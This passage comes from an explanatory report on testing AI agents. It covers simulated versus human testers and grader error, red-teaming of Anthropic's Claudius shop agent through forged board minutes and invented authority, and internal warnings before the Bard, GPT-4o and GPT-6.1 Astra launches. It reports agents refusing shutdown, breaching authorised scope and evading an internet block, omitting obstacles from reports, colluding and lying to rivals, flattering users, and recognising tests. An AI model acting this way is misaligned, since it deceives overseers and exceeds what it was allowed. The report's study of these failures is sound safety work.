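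The failures also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human ones, and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. Most of the human failures began with the customer, who might misunderstand the agent or do only part of what it asked. A team that studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's mistakes and might never learn that customers can't follow its instructions.

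The people in both studies were paid volunteers playing a customer from a script. A customer who has actually lost £80 may be angrier and less patient, so the gap between bots and real customers could be wider than these studies found. Neither study tested how well bots play attackers. A bot that is too polite to pass as a customer may still play a fraudster convincingly, since fraudsters are often polite.

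A better prompt may not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini about the differences they had found, then had it try again on 50 tasks. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall score for realism fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. When the researchers compared one group of people with another, the score was 92.7. Newer and more capable models weren't reliably more realistic either.

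Simulated users can still help rank AI assistants. *MirrorBench* (2026) describes an earlier study, SimulatorArena, in which bots with detailed user profiles ranked assistants in much the same order as people did. That study covered only maths tutoring and document writing. Zhou and colleagues recommend using bots for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the conclusions. The shop could run its 1,500 conversations with bots and ask 30 employees from different departments to play Frank. The same caution applies to simulated patients, who may describe their symptoms too clearly.

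### When the grader is wrong

Realistic conversations are of little use if they are graded inaccurately. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than the participants did and overestimated how willing they would be to use it again. It scored task completion slightly too low. Deng and colleagues warn that model graders may do badly on subjective questions, such as whether an answer is biased.

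Fixed checks have their own problems. When people reviewed conversations that τ-bench's software had marked as failures, they judged 70.6% of them successful. They judged 33% of the conversations it had passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The people weren't always right, because a conversation can please the customer but break the rules, for example by granting a forbidden refund. But a simple database check can miss a correct refusal or a solution that the test's designers didn't expect.

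False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose 60 of the shop's 1,500 conversations contain a real failure, and the grader catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless conversations. It then flags 54 real failures and 72 harmless conversations. The shop fixes the chatbot and runs the grid again, and this time only 20 of the 1,500 conversations contain a real failure. At the same error rates, the grader flags 18 real failures and 74 harmless conversations, so the share of flags that are false alarms rises from 57% to 80%.

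| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 60 (4.0%) | 20 (1.3%) |
| Real failures caught | 54 | 18 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 72 | 74 |
| Total flagged | 126 (8.4%) | 92 (6.1%) |
| Share of flags that are real failures | 43% | 20% |

The failure rate measured by the grader was more than twice the true rate before the fix and more than four times the true rate after it. The fix removed two-thirds of the failures, but the number of flags fell by only 27%. A manager who looked only at the flags might conclude that the fix had hardly worked.

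If the shop knows how often its grader is wrong, it can correct the total:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of failures caught − false alarm rate)

Before the fix, this gives (8.4 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) = 4.0%, which is right. To find the false alarm rate, people have to grade some of the conversations themselves. If they check 100 harmless ones and the grader flagged five, the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The formula gives a failure rate of about 7% at the low end of that range and below zero at the high end. The shop needs a much larger sample before the correction is worth making.

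Reviewers who read all 126 flagged conversations from the first round can throw out the 72 false alarms, but they won't find the six failures the grader missed, which are among the 1,374 conversations it passed. If they also read a random 100 of those, they have only about a 36% chance of seeing any of the six. They would do better to choose conversations where a missed failure is more likely or more harmful, such as all those in which the chatbot looked up an order for someone who wasn't the buyer, which would have led them to Frank.

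## Anthropic's staff and a newsroom against the same shopkeeping agent

In spring 2025, Anthropic's model Claude began running a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, where employees could spend real money or try to trick it. Late that year, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists try versions of the same agent. Project Vend, as Anthropic calls it, was a research project rather than a launch test, but it is a useful case because companies rarely publish what both their own staff and outsiders found in one system.

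### The shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes a shop consisting of a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic ran it with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was Claude Sonnet 3.7, instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Vedomosti's *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026) says the first phase ran from 13 March to 17 April 2025 and that the shop had no locks, so customers paid on trust.

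Claudius could search the web for products, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It kept notes on matters such as cash flow because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. It could also email wholesalers, but the emails went to Andon Labs, which played the wholesalers without telling Claudius. Andon Labs employees did the physical work, such as restocking the shelves when Claudius asked.

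### Discounts and a blue blazer

Anthropic's employees immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions for making harmful substances, so it might have done well in an ordinary jailbreak test.

Claudius was much easier to talk into a discount. Employees got many discount codes from it over Slack, and others used those codes to lower prices it had already quoted them. It gave some goods away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube, a heavy metal block sold as a novelty. One employee had asked for a cube as a joke, and others then asked for them too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, then bought a large number to sell for less than it had paid. That purchase caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

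Claudius made some mistakes without being tricked. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells online for $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation with Sarah at Andon Labs, though nobody named Sarah worked there. When a real Andon employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's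 security staff. Its notes then described a meeting, also invented, in which security said someone had altered it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius then resumed running the shop.

Anthropic doesn't know what caused this. It admits that the set-up was misleading in some ways. For example, Claudius was told it was using email when it was using Slack. The company doesn't describe anyone trying to provoke the episode.

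### What Anthropic changed

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), came out on 18 December. Anthropic had moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, without training either model to run a shop or adding new defences against jailbreaks. Most of the other changes were to Claudius's tools and procedures.

| Change | Purpose | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Stock list shows what each item cost | Prevent sales at a loss | No separate figure |
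| Claudius must research price and delivery before quoting | Prevent guesses | Higher prices and longer, more realistic waits |
| Payment links | Collect money before ordering | No separate figure |
| A "CEO" agent, Seymour Cash | Set targets and limit giveaways | Fewer discounts, more refunds |
| A merchandise agent, Clothius | Leave Claudius to sell food and drink | Many of its products made a profit |

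Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and Claudius opened shops in Anthropic's New York and London offices. Anthropic considers the compulsory research one of the most useful changes but is less sure about the CEO, Seymour. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items halved. The fall in discounts alone made the CEO look more effective than it was, because refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up an item's full price. Seymour refused over 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many, or roughly nine in ten.

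Seymour and Claudius used the same underlying model, which Anthropic thinks is why they had many of the same weaknesses. Seymour was apparently weak at arithmetic. In one message it put the gap between revenue of $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000 at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

Anthropic acknowledges that discounts fell partly because its employees had begun to tire of asking for them.

The employees had found other tricks. One proposed a contract to fix the price of 400 pounds of onions in advance, with the shop paying the difference if the price rose and the customer paying if it fell. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. A tester who didn't know about the law could have read the conversation and judged it acceptable.

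When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius offered them work as a security guard at $10 an hour, which was well below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. When employees were voting on a name for the CEO agent, one claimed without evidence that their whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", then suggested changing it to "Big Mihir" after a colleague. Claudius announced that Mihir had become the actual CEO, and the organisers had to step in.

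Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with more than 500 users. Andon also put one in the office of xAI, a rival of Anthropic, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*. On most days, people tried to fool each machine several times.

At an office that Andon doesn't name, people copied an Andon employee's Slack profile. The agent could see only users' names, so it couldn't tell the copy from the original, and it agreed to resell MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody received one, because a human had to make the final purchase.

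Another agent sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer bought 1,000 of these credits, worth $50,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 bill out of that credit. During the same promotion it agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It estimated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 in return for $40. After someone asked whether the promotion was affordable, the agent consulted Andon and cancelled the orders.

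### The Wall Street Journal's turn

After many months, Anthropic noticed that its employees were attacking Claudius less often. It wanted fresh testers in a setting it didn't control, so it offered the agent to the Journal. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025), which the Greek news outlet To Vima also carried, describes the result. The test began in mid-November 2025 and lasted three weeks, with nearly 70 journalists in the Slack channel. Joanna Stern stocked the shelves and recorded their contents herself.

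The shop started with a budget of $1,000. Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, a Hebrew version of the article, adds that a human had to approve orders at first. Later, Claudius could make single purchases of up to $80 without approval.

The first version used Sonnet 3.7, as in Anthropic's first phase. It followed its rules while only a handful of people were in the channel, but began breaking them after the rest joined. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, living in a university basement in Moscow. Claudius announced a giveaway that was supposed to last a day. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity, told Claudius it was breaking that rule, and ordered it to stop charging. Claudius cut every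 price to zero.

Around the same time, Claudius approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, supposedly for marketing, along with a live fish and several bottles of wine. It gave them all away. By then, To Vima reports, the shop was more than $1,000 in the red. The Journal's headline put the loss at hundreds of dollars. The article doesn't explain the difference, but it may be because the paper returned the PlayStation.

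A PlayStation 5 costs far more than $80, so a person presumably approved the order, a stage the $5 MacBooks never reached. That person may have missed the problem or let the order through to see what would happen. Either way, the loss reflects their decision as well as the agent's.

After a week, the journalists received the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. Claudius again rejected price cuts and special requests for a while. Long returned with a PDF purporting to show that the shop was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the Journal's employees. She also produced minutes of a fictitious board meeting, which named people in the Slack channel as board members and recorded votes to suspend Seymour's powers and stop all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, which accepted it after the two discussed it, and everything was free again.

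Anthropic's employees had already met most of the underlying failures.

| Failure | Anthropic's employees | The journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in over prices | Discount codes and a free tungsten cube | All goods free, under both versions |
| Believes claims about authority | A colleague becomes CEO through an unproven vote | An invented company rule and forged minutes |
| Makes things up | A nonexistent supplier contact and payment account | Cash supposedly left beside the machine |
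| Agrees to unsuitable deals | An illegal onion contract | Offers to buy stun guns and cigarettes |

The newsroom's main addition was forged paperwork, which neither of Anthropic's reports mentions. Even this built on a known weakness, since Claudius had been willing to replace its boss because one person claimed to speak for a group of voters. Convincing forged minutes were likely to work too.

### A second newsroom, and newer models

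Anthropic does not appear to have published a report on a third phase. It has run another staff experiment, *Project Deal*, in which Claude agents bought and sold on behalf of employees for a week. The experiment tested whether agents could make deals that people liked and whether stronger models would do better than weaker ones, so it was closer to economics than to red-teaming.

Andon repeated the newsroom test in 2026, when about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune used an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Fortune (2026) says Andon's technology is powered by Claude but doesn't name the model.

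Vendo refused to buy edible insects, firearms or marijuana. One editor used Claude to write a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and presented a request as official, but Vendo rejected it. It also refused to shut itself down and hand control to a human when a staff member asked. This refusal may have been right if the staff member had no authority over the system, but it would be a serious failure if they did. Lichtenberg doesn't say whether they did.

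Ordinary work caused more trouble. When dozens of requests came in at once, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods barely arrived in time. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon, said the agent was "really good" with a single task but became overwhelmed when people asked for a hundred things in parallel.

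The rejected letter is encouraging, but one failed forgery doesn't show that Andon has solved the problem. Vendo had a different task from Claudius and about a third as many people trying to fool it. Long also had three weeks to learn what worked.

In simulations, newer models have shown almost the opposite fault to Claudius's generosity. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports on Vending-Bench 2, in which Andon has models run a simulated vending business. Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average across five runs. In a version with competing machines, the model fixed prices with its rivals, steered them towards expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026), a forum post linking to TechCrunch's coverage, indicates that Claude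 Opus 5 also lied and colluded in a test published in July 2026.

Nobody has shown that these models would treat real office customers the same way. But employees focused on getting free snacks could easily fail to notice an agent lying to suppliers or overcharging people who don't haggle. A company that upgrades its model may therefore need to change what its testers look for.

### How far the comparison goes

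The reports don't show that journalists are better red-teamers than Anthropic's employees. Neither group published how many attempts it made, so their attack success rates can't be compared. Anthropic doesn't say how many employees took part, and both Anthropic and the Journal selected the stories they considered worth telling.

The groups also had different reasons to attack the shop. Anthropic's employees had months to use it, and many actually wanted to buy snacks or branded T-shirts. The journalists had three weeks with a shop that was new to them, and they needed material for an article. They also received a second version that Anthropic had already improved in response to its employees' tricks. A fairer test would give new groups of employees and outsiders separate copies of the same version, with the same budget and amount of time.

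The results also provide little evidence about the Claude products that Anthropic sells. Logan Graham, who leads its Frontier Red Team, told the Journal that the model in the experiment had fewer safeguards than the ones available to Claude's users. No launch depended on the outcome. Graham welcomed the failures as things to fix, but a product manager with a release date might have argued that real customers wouldn't forge board minutes to get snacks.

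A narrower, better-supported conclusion is that after months of attacks by people who work on AI, the agent still had a weakness that one reporter could exploit within about two weeks.

It is less clear why she succeeded. Anthropic and Andon suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as instructions and conversations filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. They could test this by giving the same forged documents to a fresh copy of Claudius. If the copy accepted them straight away, the long history would not be the main cause.

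### Failures that take weeks

Testers in a one-hour chat contest might have persuaded Claudius to give them a discount, but they would not have seen it break a promise days later. During the first phase, an employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic's staff, who made up about 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would get rid of discount codes. A tester who left at that point would have recorded a successful correction, but within days Claudius was offering the codes again.

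The invented colleague appeared 18 days after the shop opened, if Vedomosti's date is right. Other problems arose when no customer was involved. Claudius and Seymour sometimes exchanged messages all night, drifting from business into talk of "eternal transcendence". Anthropic later reduced these conversations with firmer instructions. In another case, customers wanted refunds, which Andon's staff had to handle by hand. When the staff didn't respond for a while, the CEO agent began describing a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and created many useless notes and tasks.

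Using real money also lets testers judge the agent's behaviour by its accounts. A supplier's invoice can show that the agent is selling a tungsten cube at a loss, even if its friendly message to the customer looks like good service. Testers can also see when a fix has only replaced one kind of loss with another, as when refunds replaced discounts. A small budget and human approval of large purchases limit the losses, but people still have to move the stock.

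Andon's staff could check almost every customer conversation, but they could not read all the agents' reasoning, tool use and messages to one another. The company therefore has other language models check short, overlapping stretches of the record for obvious misbehaviour. These stretches contain too little of the history to show whether many of the agents' statements are true, so Andon also runs a slower review of much longer ones. Andon also asks the agents to reflect on their goals every day, and it reads notes that it has told them are private.

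It also helps if testers know which tools the agent has. An agent based on GPT-5 claimed to have a script that filled an Amazon shopping cart and stopped before payment. When an Andon employee challenged it, the agent gave a name for the script and listed its inputs. The employee knew that no such tool existed, but an ordinary customer would have had little reason to doubt the claim.

Even a long test doesn't reproduce normal use if customers spend much of their time trying to trick the agent. Andon accepts some loss of realism because the constant attacks give it cheap safety testing. If models start to detect that their situation is unusual, the company may put more of its machines in places where people mostly want to buy a drink.

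## Three releases and what internal warnings changed

Anthropic could welcome Claudius's failures because it had no launch to delay. Google and OpenAI faced harder decisions when people inside each company raised concerns about an AI tool shortly before its planned release. Google launched its Bard chatbot in 2023 despite them. OpenAI launched a ChatGPT update in 2025 and withdrew it within days. It abandoned the release of another model in 2026.

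### Google's Bard, 2023

Google announced Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, on 6 February 2023. Bard got a fact wrong about the James Webb Space Telescope in a promotional video. The following week, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked all employees to spend two to four hours that week testing Bard, according to Business Insider. Testers gave feedback on the quality and safety of its answers and on their "groundedness" (roughly, whether reliable sources support them). A vice president responsible for search also asked staff to correct wrong answers by hand, according to *Google Tasks Employees With Editing Generative AI Chatbot Bard’s Wrong Answers*.

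Google's internal testing of its chatbot was partly dogfooding and partly red-teaming. In a memo quoted by CMSWire, Pichai used the word "dogfood" and asked employees to "pressure test" the chatbot. In a second memo five weeks later, on launch day, he thanked 80,000 employees for their help (Business Today, *'Things can go wrong'*, 2023). That was just under half of Google's workforce, which Gizmodo put at over 170,000. If they each gave the two to four hours he asked for, they spent 160,000 to 320,000 hours in total, though the memo doesn't give the actual figure. Google also invited 10,000 "trusted testers" from various backgrounds.

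Some Google employees harshly criticized Bard, according to *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried in Insurance Journal that drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee posted in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

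These comments don't show how often Bard failed, or how many of the 7,000 views came from people who objected. But the complaint about landing a plane was specific enough to check. Google could have asked Bard for landing advice 100 times in different words and had a pilot grade the answers. Bloomberg doesn't say whether anyone did this, or whether Google fixed the answers about flying and diving before the launch.

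Google also had a formal review. Its Responsible Innovation group, led by Jen Gennai, checked products against the company's AI principles. In March, two of her reviewers recommended blocking Bard's release, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times report republished by Communications Today. People familiar with the process said Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks.

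Gennai disputed this. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, it was not the reviewers' job to say whether to proceed. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with more training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

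Those leaders were under pressure to release something. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and Google's leadership declared a "code red" the next month. Google scored each product's readiness for release in several categories. Engineers still needed 100% for child safety, but Gennai told her group that 80% or 85% might be enough for fairness. According to the Times, Google's top lawyer told the executives who reviewed advanced technology that Pichai was pushing hard to release the company's AI. Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot about six weeks before Bard.

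Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that applied its AI principles. It told the Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates. At first, only people in the United States and Britain could join the waiting list, and Bard worked only in English. But Pichai had already planned to let trusted testers use Bard before the public, so it is unclear how much of this caution came from the warnings. Some employees thought Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

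Pichai told staff on launch day that "things will go wrong." The same day, a security researcher asked Bard which side it took in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Bard's answer expressed hope that the court would break up Google's monopoly, as Prakash (2023) reports in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*. Google said Bard shouldn't endorse a viewpoint on subjective topics. The answer was embarrassing but much less serious than bad advice on landing a plane.

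### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

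OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, OpenAI rates them using several "reward signals", and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

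Before the launch, the company had several kinds of evidence about the new version.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI gives no separate result |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
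| Expert testers | How the model behaves in long, informal use | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

The expert testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written guidelines for model behavior. Even so, they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots. But its pre-launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy.

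OpenAI therefore had to weigh favorable measurements against a vague feeling that something was wrong. It launched the update because trial users had responded well, and later called the launch "the wrong call".

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then used ratings to help judge the result. A model that has learned to flatter people will probably do well in such a trial, because many people enjoy flattery. A larger trial would have measured the model's popularity more precisely without revealing why it was popular. The expert testers were vague, but they judged the model against written guidelines that discourage sycophancy, so their opinion was a more independent check.

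The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could replace the model because it controls the servers ChatGPT runs on, but it couldn't undo any bad advice the model had already given.

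In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer, called that post "relatively thin" but was delighted with the fuller account of 2 May, which reminded him of the reports engineers write after a service fails.

In that account, OpenAI adopted a rule that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, made-up answers and personality, could block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and planned to let some volunteers try certain models early and give direct feedback.

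The rule would have given the expert testers' unease more weight in April. But OpenAI doesn't say how many testers would have to object, who would decide whether an objection was serious enough, or what evidence would allow the launch to go ahead despite it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was meant for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and could handle complex tasks with less human help than earlier models. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision, a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

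Explaining why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or for telling users what work it had done, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Jain also told the Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two safety evaluations. The Journal didn't identify the evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

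Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to say accurately what it had or hadn't done. Several outlets say the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, but it is unclear whether OpenAI chose the word "deceptive". Rai attributes it to the company, while Free Press Journal attributes the finding only to the Journal's report. Jain's quoted remarks are milder and would also fit a model that described its work inaccurately by mistake.

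Jain said there was a trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard, but a model that keeps going may also go too far. Suppose the returns chatbot can't refund a customer because the original card has expired. It could give up, ask a member of staff, or send a gift card without permission. Training it not to give up may make it more likely to ask staff, but also more likely to send the gift card. If it sends the gift card and reports only that it has "resolved the refund", the shop may not find out what it did.

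OpenAI had recently claimed progress on this problem. In July, a group of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack on a software supplier. A model can evidently do better than its predecessor on one test of staying within limits and worse on another. Outsiders can't judge how serious GPT-6.1 Astra's failures were without knowing which two evaluations it did badly on.

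The conference gave OpenAI a reason to have a new model ready, but the company had unusually strong reasons for caution. Besides the Hugging Face attack, one of its models had accessed an Australian health database. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a block on internet access and contacted a public chatbot. That agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI responded by pausing training and other work that involved tools for its most capable models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also joined calls for the industry to slow down. Releasing a model that had just failed the company's own tests for staying within limits would have been hard to defend.

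OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. By then it had cut off its most capable models' internet access and resumed training them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and its rival Anthropic was days away from going public.

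GPT-6.2 Astra had a weakness similar to one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and a related model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (how well a model acts on human intentions) but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) presumably covers this in its section headed "Blocker Deception". The problem may have been milder than in GPT-6.1 Astra, but without comparable scores for both models, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI improved the model or accepted a lower standard.

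OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better during tests than in normal use, staff may have nothing alarming to report before launch.

### Who could stop each release

The table compares the three decisions.

| | Bard | GPT-4o update | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the warning | Employees trying the chatbot, and two risk reviewers | Some expert testers | Researchers running internal tests |
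| Form of the warning | Written complaints with examples, and a risk evaluation | An impression | Worse results in two evaluations |
| Who decided | Senior leaders in product, research and business | OpenAI doesn't name them | OpenAI doesn't name them |
| Pressure to release | ChatGPT and Bing were already out | OpenAI mentions only the good user trial | A conference the next day, and competition |
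| Decision | Limited launch | Full launch, then withdrawal | No launch |

Only the warning backed by test scores stopped a release. Three cases are too few to establish that staff should always turn their concerns into numbers, and the companies' circumstances were very different. Google had no chatbot on the market in early 2023, so each week of delay left users with ChatGPT or Bing. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and keep selling GPT-6 Astra.

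Google's history suggests competition influences release decisions. In 2020 it developed a similar chatbot, Meena, but considered it too risky to release, according to three people who spoke to the Times. At the time, no rival had a product like ChatGPT. Google released Bard in March 2023, even though two reviewers considered it unsafe.

The people who find a problem may have no power to stop a launch. Microsoft's AI Red Team depends on product teams to act on its findings. At Google, two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary. The group that approved Bard included product and business leaders, who had reasons to want it released. If the Times's sources are right, those leaders also received a version of the risk evaluation without the recommendation to block the launch. If reviewers could send their original document directly to the decision-makers,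 their recommendation would arrive intact, even if a manager added a separate note disagreeing with it.

A company also decides in advance which kinds of failure can stop a release. Before the sycophancy episode, OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mainly with malicious users. The company used its tests for deception and made-up answers more to track progress than to block launches. A model that flattered honest users could therefore pass every test that could block its launch. By September 2026, failures in scope and reporting were enough to hold back a model. This is consistent with the 2025 rule, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for changing its standards, including the Hugging Face attack.

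The three cases are also unusual because they became public. Employees leaked their complaints about Bard, users noticed the sycophancy, and OpenAI discussed GPT-6.1 Astra with a newspaper. A company that delays a product after a warning has little reason to tell anyone, whether or not the problem turns out to be real. For example, neither of the product reviews that Salesforce describes in detail blocked a launch.

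### The case for launching despite complaints

A company that waited until no tester objected would never launch anything, because testers will always find something. If only one in 1,000 of Bard's 80,000 internal testers had thought it unfit for release, that would still have been 80 people, more than enough to give a newspaper damning quotes.

It may also be wrong to compare a new tool with a perfect one. If the current version of a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of conversations and the new version does so in 1%, staff can be right about the new version's failures, but users would still be better off with it. This argument is weaker for GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests. For Bard, the closest comparison was with other companies' chatbots, and Bloomberg gives no test results to support the employees who thought Bard was safer.

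Some Google employees believed that releasing new technology early would improve it faster, because users would give feedback. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, argued more strongly for speed in a 2023 internal email. He called it an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about problems that could be fixed later, and argued that the first company to release a product would win in the long term.

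Whether a company can fix a problem after launch depends on what the tool does. OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o within days, though some users may already have acted on its advice. An agent that can spend money, delete files or enter other people's computers may do damage that its developer can't reverse. This justifies more caution about GPT-6.1 Astra than about a chatbot that only writes replies, but bad advice about flying or diving still matters because a single answer could kill someone.

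Testers' impressions can also be wrong. Experienced designers may dislike a new style that most users prefer, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its experts had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious hidden fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 8 of those 10 but also about 27 of the 90 good ones. Blocking all 35 would stop 8 bad launches and delay 27 good updates, so it would be worthwhile only if a bad launch did more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a needless delay (27 ÷ 8).

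The company can delay the launch for a few days to test whether the testers' impression is right, rather than ignore them or cancel the update. In April 2025, OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers for examples and written 200 messages in which users describe a bad plan, such as stopping their medication without seeing a doctor. It could then have given the messages to the old and new versions and had people grade the replies without knowing which version wrote them.

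If the old version had endorsed 10 of the bad plans (5%) and the new one 40 (20%), the true difference would probably have been between about 9 and 21 percentage points. That would have been a strong reason not to launch, however much users liked the new version. If both versions had endorsed about 10, OpenAI would have had a better reason to launch, although the testers might have noticed a problem that the 200 messages didn't cover.

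## Invited experts and public contests

The warnings about Bard and the two OpenAI models came from inside the companies. Developers also ask outsiders to attack their systems, from a few invited scientists to thousands of strangers competing for prizes. Outsiders can supply knowledge that the staff lack, or far more people than most companies could spare. But the company has to share secrets with them, and a badly contained test can harm uninvolved people.

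### How OpenAI works with invited experts

OpenAI has used outside testers since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the company chooses these testers and what it does with their findings.

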